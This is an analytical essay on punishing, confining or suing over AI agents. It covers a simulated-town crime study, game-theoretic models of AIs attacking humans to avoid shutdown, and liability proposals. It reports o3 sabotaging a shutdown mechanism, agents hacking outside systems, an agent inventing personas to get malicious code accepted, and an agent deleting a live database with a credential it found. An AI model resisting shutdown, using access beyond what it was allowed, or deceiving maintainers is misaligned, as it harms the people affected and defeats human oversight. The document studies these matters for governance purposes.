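In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, doubts that the usual rewards and penalties will work on AI. He examines how people control those who act on their behalf. An employer, for example, can offer a bonus or threaten dismissal because employees care about money and their careers. AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear what they would lose from a fine or a prison sentence. Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

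Developers could try to train agents to value things that punishment can take away, such as money or freedom, but Kolt thinks this might backfire. A purchasing agent that valued its own savings might choose the supplier that paid it a commission. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down, which is one of the main ways to stop an agent that misbehaves.

Kolt also notes that agents often cause harm through incompetence. A customer service agent may give the wrong refund policy because it has never encountered a similar case. Threatening to suspend the agent won't give it the knowledge it lacks.

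Kolt disagrees with Arbel and colleagues less than it seems. Kolt writes about what agents value for its own sake, while Arbel and colleagues write about what agents need to get something else. An agent that cares only about finishing a report cannot finish it while suspended, so confinement might deter it even if nobody has trained it to value freedom.

But that agent also has a reason to resist shutdown, so Kolt's worry applies to it too. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in Palisade Research's tests, and there is no sign that anyone had tried to make it value its freedom. An agent with more to lose from confinement has more reason to avoid it, whether by obeying the rules or by escaping. Deterrence leads to obedience only if escape is difficult, so it is a poor substitute for secure confinement.

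### Crime and punishment in a simulated town

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 30 November 2026) tested punishment directly, using 79 runs of a simulated town with ten AI agents. The researchers pre-registered each of the four studies, recording their hypotheses and methods before the main runs began.

The town, CoordX World, imitates an earlier simulation called Emergence World, in which the company Emergence AI gave agents a constitution and a police station but no enforcement. In the version that ran on Grok, the model family behind Elon Musk's chatbot, all ten agents died within four days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues could not get the original code, so they rebuilt the town from published material. They used a Grok model for every agent because they wanted the hardest case.

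Each living agent took one turn per game hour and chose from 39 tools for actions such as talking, working and voting. Four of the tools were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and setting fire to a building. Agents spent credits to recharge their energy and died after ten game hours without energy. They also had an Influence score. From the second study onwards, a successful punch or intimidation added 80 points to it, and in most runs a higher score meant better pay.

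The researchers compared prevention with deterrence. Under prevention, software checked each action before it took effect and blocked every crime. Under deterrence, the crime went ahead, but a victim or witness could report it. If the report was proven, the offender was penalised at once. The penalty for intimidation was 210 points.

Deterrence came in two versions. In the first, reports relied on witnesses, and the software decided at random whether each report succeeded. The chance of success came from crime statistics for New South Wales, Australia, and ranged from 6.5 per cent for arson to 48.6 per cent for intimidation. In the second, every action left a signed entry in a shared record, so a report of a real crime always succeeded.

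One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes, so the table counts the other nine agents separately. Each row adds up five runs.

| Rule | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Reports proven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Second study: reports only at the police station, three game days* | | | | |
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Penalties, with witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
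| Penalties, with a signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Third study: reports from anywhere, two game days* | | | | |
| Penalties, with witnesses | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Penalties, with a signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

Prevention necessarily stopped every crime, because the software blocked all four tools. Agents still made 124 attempts over the first two studies, 109 of them by Anchor. In a variant that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching. Blocking only the most common offence may therefore lead agents to commit another instead.

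Penalties did much worse in the second study, where crime was higher with them than without any enforcement. But agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and they seldom did. The third study removed that obstacle, and the share of crimes reported rose to about a third. The signed record proved 92 per cent of reports, compared with 42 per cent for witnesses, and the few unproven reports in the runs with the record didn't match any crime. Total crime was lower with the record in four of the five pairs of runs.

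Penalties had no visible effect on the agents that received them. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or a single turn. Agents offended again after 49 of the 57 penalties in the third study, and seven of the eight exceptions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to offend. Anchor received 54 of the penalties and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. Reporting was also risky, because offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

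### What Anchor's behaviour shows

Anchor was an unusual offender because its profile, which came from Emergence World, included instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including by "physical confrontations". In its written reasoning, it treated being reported as more conflict rather than a setback. A penalty cannot deter an agent if the penalty serves its goal. This supports Kolt's point that an agent pursues whatever people have set it to pursue, but it is weak evidence about agents whose goals a fine would hinder.

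The penalties were also too small. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that with a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty for an intimidation was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses, both less than the 80 points the crime earned. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, agents would have had to report more than 38 per cent of crimes with the record, or 78 per cent with witnesses. If all 233 of Anchor's crimes had been intimidations, it would have gained 18,640 points and lost 11,340, so a purely calculating agent would also have carried on.

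The other nine agents may have responded to the threat. In the second study they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when witnesses could prove a crime, and nine with the signed record. They are very unlikely to have learned this from seeing offenders punished, because only 11 reports succeeded with the record across all five runs. A more likely explanation is the statement in their prompt that "a reported crime is always proven". Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of guaranteed proof from the effect of announcing it.

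These numbers are small, and they varied a lot between runs under identical rules. The researchers did only three to five runs of each kind, so they did no significance tests. All the agents used the same model, which did not reason step by step before acting. Most of the crimes were intimidation, the mildest offence available, and the agents may have treated the whole experiment as a game.

The researchers also had a stake in the outcome. Two of them designed the protocol behind the signed record, and all three designed the rule system that blocked crimes. They pre-registered the studies and published every run, which limits how far this could have biased the results. But they gave the agents no way to attack the protocol, so although every attempted crime was blocked, the studies don't show that the protocol would withstand a skilled hacker.

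The experiment tested fines, not custody, so Anchor remained free to offend again on its next turn. Suspending it for a day would have prevented its crimes that day, even if it learned nothing.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite *Law in Silico*, in which simulated crime fell when agents perceived punishments as more severe, though each agent made only one decision. In a game about donating to others, costly punishment helped agents built on one model to keep cooperating. In a simulated market with 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than penalties or a court.

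Changing the agent may affect its behaviour more than changing the penalty. After a Claude model attacked outside systems during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic replayed the situation with newer Claude models. The newer models began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the original. They differed from the original in many ways, so the replays don't isolate the cause of the drop, but nobody had threatened them with a penalty.

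### When the authority that punishes is dishonest

In the first three studies, an honest program ran the town and judged every report. The fourth study divided the ten agents among three organisations and put one of them in charge of the platform. When the host was honest, no agent committed a crime.

The researchers then programmed the host organisation to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from its log, and had its agents file false reports against the other organisations. Over five runs, Anchor, which belonged to the host, committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed, but it upheld all 55 false reports, each of which led to a penalty for an innocent agent.

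When every organisation kept and checked its own copy of the record, the same tricks failed. The other organisations rejected the crimes before they took effect, and none of the 55 false reports succeeded. The design guaranteed this result as long as the other two organisations were honest.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected the agents of the two honest organisations to stop reporting or to retaliate. Instead, these agents filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and they attacked the host's agents no more often than under an honest host. No agent proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents from the town, although the rules allowed it.

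The innocent agents therefore did not resist their punishment in a way that would have exposed the fraud. If real agents are equally passive, an authority that confines them cannot rely on their protests to reveal its mistakes. Somebody else has to be able to check the evidence, which is also an assumption of the proposals for a fair hearing.

### Why threatening shutdown might lead to conflict

Anchor could afford its penalties. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider the opposite problem, in which AI systems expect to lose everything whether they behave well or not. They have in mind future systems of roughly human ability that would have some goals people don't share and would be able to predict how people will act.

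The law treats AI systems as property, so their owners may delete or retrain them at will. Owners have good reason to do so, because they see any computing power a system spends on its own goals as wasted. If the system resists, the police and the courts will take the owner's side. A system that can foresee this has a reason to act before its owner does.

Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between AIs and humans in which each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans means shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely, so permanent confinement would count as an attack. An attack by AIs is anything that permanently prevents humans from pursuing their own goals. The numbers in the table measure how well each side does.

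| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave AIs alone, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both kept the peace.

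In this situation, legal penalties do not deter AIs. The AIs already expect humans to shut them down, so making shutdown the penalty for bad behaviour adds nothing to what they expect to lose. The additional loss from offending, *F* in the deterrence condition, is therefore zero.

Salib and Goldstein stress that the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact figures. They assume that a successful attacker takes the loser's resources, that striking is better than being struck, and that fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. The conclusion changes if attacks are less profitable. If a one-sided attack were worth only 2,500, each side would do better to keep the peace as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

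Some proposals for AI rights center on a promise not to delete AIs, which might seem to solve the problem. Salib and Goldstein model such a promise as a transfer. Humans still make AIs work for them but treat them well enough that AIs get a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. AIs then obey, because they would get only 1,000 from a fight. Humans also do better than if they left AIs alone, which would give them 3,000.

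This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans and AIs would have only 3,999 to divide. AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans more than 3,000 to keep the arrangement, so no division would satisfy both. AIs might also doubt that humans would keep a promise that requires them to give something up every day.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Without an enforceable contract, each party would be tempted to take what the other offered and give nothing back. Both do better by keeping the bargain when either can sue the other for cheating.

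In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000, but attacking ends the trade. If trade continues, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades, and peace has become the better choice. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has a similar effect on people. For example, Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today.

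Penalties would also begin to work, because an AI with money and customers has something to lose. A court could fine it in proportion to the offence or bar it from some kinds of business, as it might bar a dishonest lawyer from practising. The law could also require AIs to record how they use computing power and forbid them to improve their own abilities without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein would base the fine for breaking such a rule on how much the breach helped the AI become uncontrollable, so the fine could be large even if the breach had not yet harmed anyone.

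The proposal depends heavily on the AI being patient. In the model, future trades are worth as much as present ones, and Salib and Goldstein say that relaxing this assumption would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, less than the 5,000 an attack is worth. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the loss of value is below 0.06 per cent per trade. That limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20 per cent a year with one trade a day, but only 0.7 per cent a year with one a month. An AI that thought humans might shut it down anyway would discount the future more heavily.

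Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans will for a long time, even if AIs become better at every task, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on everything. An AI could pay people to maintain its computers while it did more profitable work. This argument fails if people use up energy or other resources that AIs value more than human labour.

Trade also fails to restrain an AI strong enough to win a war with almost no losses. Rights to trade could help an AI become that strong by letting it save money and buy computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein therefore oppose giving AIs rights to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private. They think rights to trade would still reduce the danger overall, because in their model a capable AI without those rights would attack anyway.

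Treating all AIs as one player is a further simplification. Salib and Goldstein defend it by noting that copies with identical goals may act as a single decision-maker. But if AIs have many different goals, one might attack while the rest trade peacefully. People might then retaliate against all of them, giving the peaceful ones less reason to trust the arrangement.

Even under the best assumptions, trade doesn't eliminate the danger. If either side expects the other to attack, its best response is still to attack, since a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept this and argue that legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

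The model does not apply to systems that people can reliably switch off, and Salib and Goldstein put today's AI in that category. So it gives no reason why OpenAI should have hesitated in July. But it suggests that threatening to delete more capable systems would be a poor way to govern them, particularly if they expected deletion anyway. That supports Alexander and Simon's case for suspension with a real prospect of release.

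### The wish to punish a machine

People may want to punish an agent even if punishment would not change how agents behave, and evidence about deterrence cannot show whether such retribution is justified. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that robots would create a "retribution gap". He expected people harmed by a machine to look for someone to blame, even though the machine could not deserve punishment and its makers might have done nothing wrong.

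Gabriel Lima and three co-authors surveyed 3,315 people online for *Explaining the Punishment Gap of AI and Robots* (2020). Respondents held AI systems and robots responsible for harm and thought they should be punished, even though they did not believe the machines had mental states. Respondents also doubted that punishment would achieve its usual purposes. They were unwilling to let machines own assets or have physical independence, which would make most of the obvious penalties, such as fines and imprisonment, impossible.

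Lima and colleagues published an expanded version in 2021, with a second study that brought the total to 3,559 people. As in the earlier version, respondents wanted to punish machines but did not expect punishment to deter them or to deliver retribution.

Both versions appeared before ChatGPT, when few people had used anything like today's agents, so they are weak evidence of what the public would want now. If the attitudes have lasted, people who don't expect punishment to work may still demand that officials punish an agent. Publicly deleting the agent could satisfy them without making anyone safer. Danaher also warned that the search for someone to blame could produce scapegoats. A company that had ignored warnings about an agent could blame the agent, delete it and carry on as before.

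## Punishing developers and operators instead

A company that can blame its agent for a break-in has less reason to examine what its own staff did. Some lawyers and officials therefore think the law should punish developers and operators instead of confining agents. People decide what an agent can access and who monitors it, and courts can fine or imprison people but not software.

### The choices behind a "rogue" agent

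In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human qualities to AI agents. He thinks it obscures more important issues. One such issue is people giving agents access by mistake. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, agents from Anthropic and Meta hacked companies after someone mistakenly gave them internet access during tests.

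An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, shows how much access matters. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with a password in April. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and backups. This took about nine seconds. The agent broke the written safety rules PocketOS had given it, but the credential permitted the deletion, and the cloud provider didn't ask anyone to confirm it. Confining that agent would have left the credential in the file, where another agent could have found it.

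Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, makes a similar argument. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". *A view from DC*, by Zweifel-Keegan, quotes him as saying that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson added that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails showed that it had done what it was told.

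That last claim is too strong. In July, OpenAI told its agents to attack test programs, but they also attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. In a test at the UK AI Security Institute, an agent invented several people to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. Human choices gave these agents the opportunity but don't fully explain what they did. Ferguson's conclusion can hold without the claim, though, because the law often holds employers liable for what employees do against instructions.

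Ferguson also has a narrower view of developers' liability than his remarks suggest. In 2024 he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, he would hold such a tool's provider liable only if the provider knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool to break the law. Under that rule, someone who orders an agent to commit fraud is responsible, but the agent's developer usually isn't.

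The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, and plans to seek testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The agency can act against unfair business practices without proving intent. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, so its existing powers may not deter a large developer.

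### Limits built into software

Georgia Tech's Deven Desai, who teaches business law, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) that ordinary software engineering can discipline AI agents better than rules made for people can. Agency law governs people who act for others, such as an estate agent selling a client's house. It relies on the agent's fear of losing pay or owing damages, but software isn't aware of penalties the way a person is. Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law to identify problems and look for technical solutions to them.

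One solution is client-server architecture, in which the agent can only send requests to somebody else's computer, which can reject them. Another is the application programming interface (API), which defines the requests a service accepts from other programs. Desai and Riedl also rely on value alignment, which means training a model to avoid harmful actions, and on explanations that let a user prevent or reverse a mistake.

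Desai and Riedl give the example of a manager who tells an assistant to get a document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant spends $150 on a courier when the post would have cost $75. Under agency law, the question is whether the assistant reasonably believed that the manager would have agreed. If the assistant were software, the manager could set a $100 limit in advance, and a payment service could reject the $150 booking whether or not the software feared punishment.

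Under the law, a human agent owes a duty of loyalty and must put the principal's interests first. Computer science's theory of agents has no equivalent, so Desai and Riedl also want developers to include loyalty in alignment training.

Their approach works well when an agent makes requests in the normal way and the service has set sensible limits. US online retail already handles more than $1 trillion of sales a year with such controls. But the July agents used stolen credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get around the company's controls, and at PocketOS the cloud provider's system accepted a deletion that it should have checked first. Engineering can restrain an agent without punishing it, but only if it is done properly, and liability gives companies a financial reason to do that.

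### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence claim requires proof that the defendant was careless. Under English law, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused a loss. The harm must also have been foreseeable, which is hard to prove when an agent does something nobody has seen before.

One test of carelessness compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Suppose a cloud provider could spend $40,000 a year to require a second confirmation before any customer's database is deleted. Without it, a 2 per cent annual chance of a $5 million loss gives an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The confirmation would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent and the expected loss to $25,000. Leaving it out is negligent because it would reduce the expected loss by $75,000 for $40,000. A provider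 that adopts it has been careful, so its customers bear the remaining $25,000.

Under strict liability, the provider pays for the harm its agents cause, however careful it was. It therefore has a reason to look for better precautions that a court would not have thought to demand, and to keep agents away from work where the risk left after precautions is greater than the profit. But it may also abandon a service that would have benefited other people more than it harmed them.

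English law applies strict liability to the keepers of dangerous animals, and Krook suggests a similar rule for people who release dangerous agents. The Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of a tiger pay for any damage it does. The keeper of a dog generally pays only if they knew that particular dog was dangerous. Krook expects it to be similarly difficult to hold someone liable for an agent that has never misbehaved before, so the rule would work best if legislators decided in advance which agents to treat as dangerous regardless of their record.

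*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that follow these models. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack, a standard similar to negligence. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

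### Florida's proposal on aiding a crime

A prosecutor might instead charge a company with helping somebody commit a crime. Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as though they had committed it. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, applied this rule to ChatGPT after a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, because the accused man had used the chatbot. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it "would be charged as a principal in first-degree murder", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

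Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. He demanded documents including charts of the company's executives and managers on three dates, one of them the day of the shooting, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. In June he filed a separate civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed safety warnings.

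On 8 September Uthmeier proposed a law that would let prosecutors seek criminal penalties against businesses that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime. These businesses would include companies with practical control over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) lists fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring among the penalties. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds that the state could suspend a company. A suspension that stopped a company from serving Florida would also exclude every agent that depends on its models, including harmless ones.

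Uthmeier's office did not release the full text. He planned to draft the legislation with lawmakers before their next session, as The Florida Channel's *9/8/26 Capitol Update Extended* (2026) reported. The most important missing detail is what a company would have to know to be criminally liable. If the law required no knowledge, a business that merely resells a chatbot could face criminal charges over a conversation it never saw. Uthmeier's comments suggest that knowledge will matter, at least for individuals. He conceded that you "can't lock up a company behind bars" and said his office was examining how aware and involved executives had been, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

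An English case shows why it is hard to hold developers and operators liable under existing law. In 2021 the police caught Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had told a chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to kill the Queen, and it had called this "very wise". Under English law, a few words of encouragement can make someone an accessory if they intend to encourage the crime. Krook argues that a human friend who replied as the chatbot did would probably have been guilty. But the chatbot had no intent that the law recognises, and the company behind it had not written the words. The judge who sentenced Chail did not consider whether Replika was liable.

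### Who could be charged after a test goes wrong

Suppose a developer sends an unreleased model to an outside company for testing. An engineer there leaves an internet connection open by mistake, and an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital could sue the testing company for negligence, and perhaps the developer too if it supplied the model without adequate safeguards or instructions. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no settled answer to how courts would divide the blame.

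Criminal charges would be harder to bring. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, requires that a person intentionally gain access. The engineer was careless but did not intend to enter the hospital's network, and neither did anyone else. US courts usually attribute an employee's intent to the company, so if no employee had the intent, the company normally has none either. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents for this reason, although he does not consider agents independent of their creators. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anyone being liable under existing law.

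Prosecutors would therefore look for someone who knew about the attack and let it continue. According to OpenAI, its responders discovered the July intrusion a week after Hugging Face had ended it. On-call staff had decided in June that they didn't need to stop a suspicious run, but they could hardly have intended an attack that had not yet begun. These facts support a negligence claim much better than a hacking charge.

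One way around the problem is systems intentionality, an approach from Australian law that Krook describes, in which a court can infer a company's state of mind from its policies and practices. If a company kept testing hacking agents without isolating them, a court could find it reckless even if no single employee was. But recklessness isn't enough under the US hacking law, so Congress would have to create a new offence of recklessly allowing an agent to break in.

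### When an agent organises the crime

An agent can also use platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork to hire people who don't know what they are taking part in. Krook imagines an agent that plans a terrorist attack and pays one person to buy fertiliser, another to rent storage space and a third to buy tickets to a sporting event. Each job is legal. The law treats someone used in this way as an "innocent agent" and punishes whoever planned the crime, but here the planner is software.

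In another of Krook's examples, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook works out who would be criminally liable in five scenarios.

| What happens | User | Developer | Hired workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A harmless instruction leads to a crime | No | No | Only if they knew |
| The user orders a crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | If they knew or avoided knowing |
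| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Only if they knew |
| Several users direct the agent | Depends on each one's intent | Unlikely | If they knew or avoided knowing |
| Agents direct other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Only if they knew |

Krook also includes the agent in each scenario, which makes 20 outcomes, and concludes that a party escapes liability in nine of them. That figure exaggerates the gap, because the agent is the party in five of the nine, and the count includes parties who may have done nothing wrong. A better measure is whether anyone is liable. A user who orders a crime is liable. The serious gaps arise when none of the hired workers knew of the crime and either a harmless instruction went wrong or the user stays hidden. Krook warns that when the user is hidden, the police may be tempted to pursue the workers because they are the only people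 the police can find.

He rejects punishing the agent, partly because the user could open a new chat window and repeat the crime with another instance. He also argues that agents feel no guilt, so an agent's promise to do better creates a "dangerous illusion of obedience". The PocketOS agent wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated, but this didn't guarantee that it would follow them next time. These are good reasons not to rely on punishment or remorse, but they aren't reasons against stopping an agent that is still doing damage.

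Krook would fill the gaps by making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and by making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for risks to society as a whole. The rule for hired workers seems too harsh, since someone paid to buy tickets has no practical way to discover the rest of the plan.

### Calls for prison

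Arthur Goldstuck, who runs the South African technology research firm World Wide Worx, wants penalties that a company cannot pay for its executives. In Mawson (2026), *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, he compares self-regulation by AI companies to a wolf guarding a henhouse and says the only workable guardrails carry "serious consequences, like jail time". The Sanders–Casar bill would also impose prison sentences, but for breaking its ban on superintelligence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has subpoenaed OpenAI, said developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable", but he did not mention prison.

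Prison could deter an executive whose company treats fines as a business expense. But it would be unjust to imprison people for accidents they could not have prevented, and proving personal fault raises the problem of intent again. The threat of prison could also discourage staff from reporting incidents. An engineer who notices that an agent has reached the internet should report it immediately, but is less likely to do so if the report could be used against them at trial. Prison terms for concealing an incident would avoid this problem, because prompt reporting would then be the safest choice.

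### Where liability fails

A court cannot fine a principal who doesn't exist or can't be found, so liability for a self-sovereign agent can fall only on someone else who is at fault, such as a host. Even a known company may be unable to pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Suppose a start-up has $50 million, and its agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the start-up cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year. It will not spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent five times that amount in expected harm.

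Compulsory insurance would help. An insurer covering the full $1 billion would charge at least $10 million a year without the safeguard and could charge far less with it. But insurers have little experience of such accidents and may refuse to cover the worst ones.

In a 2024 paper, Weil proposed using punitive damages to penalise smaller incidents that could have become uninsurable disasters. If the start-up had a 20 per cent chance each year of causing a minor incident of the same kind, damages of $47.5 million for each one would add $9.5 million to its expected loss, bringing the total to $10 million. The start-up would then buy the safeguard, provided the safeguard prevented both kinds of incident. But the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual loss. If the minor incident did $1 million of harm, the award would be 47.5 times that.

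Speed also makes agents hard to supervise. If an agent takes 600 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checking takes five hours. A company could review only critical actions, but Krook points out that these are often hard to identify. An ordinary email becomes critical if it contains company secrets. Strict liability handles this problem better than negligence because a company that cannot watch its agent must still pay for the harm. The company can respond by limiting what the agent can do, as PocketOS could have done by removing the credential beforehand. But a lawsuit is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds or an attack that lasts a week.

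### An agent that takes the blame

Blaming agents could also weaken human liability. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline refused to honour it. Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, but Desai and Riedl fear that describing software as though it were a person could eventually give agents legal personhood and shield their owners from liability.

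Holding an agent responsible need not excuse its developer or operator. An employee's guilt doesn't automatically excuse the employer, and O'Keefe and colleagues would give agents legal duties without making them legal persons. But in Florida, a defendant in most negligence cases pays only its own share of the damages. Suppose an agent costs a customer $100,000, and a jury assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the agent and 30 per cent to its owner. If the law treated the agent as a separate wrongdoer with no money, the customer might collect only $30,000. A law that gave agents duties should therefore make the principal pay the agent's share as well.

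A company run by agents could similarly shield its owners. If A-corps limited their owners' losses as ordinary companies do, an owner could put a risky agent in an A-corp with $10,000 in its account and keep the profits elsewhere. Requiring each A-corp to hold enough insurance would make this much less attractive.

### Suspension without an offender

Liability therefore leaves several cases uncovered. Some agents have no identifiable principal, and some principals cannot pay or are beyond the court's reach. Even a rich and conscientious owner may need time to find out what an agent is doing, while the harm continues. Emergency suspension addresses the problem of delay, and it can help in the other cases if someone within the court's reach controls the machines the agent runs on.

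Aviation shows how restricting a product and punishing its maker can work together. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max killed 346 people, regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019 as a safety measure, without having to decide whether Boeing had committed a crime. US regulators let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed its software. In a separate case, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. In 2022, a jury acquitted a former Boeing pilot, the only individual to stand trial.

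An order to suspend an agent could depend only on evidence of present danger. It should include no finding about what the agent deserves, and a company should not be able to cite it as proof that the agent was to blame. Whoever carries out the order should preserve the agent's records, because victims may need them to show that the company was careless.

The order could also make intent easier to prove. Before receiving it, a company can plausibly say it didn't know its agent was breaking into a hospital. That defence becomes much weaker if the company reads the evidence and deliberately keeps the agent running. The same applies to a hosting company whose customer turns out to be an agent with no owner. The company may have done nothing wrong by renting out the server, but once officials have shown it what the agent is doing, it has to decide whether to keep the server running.
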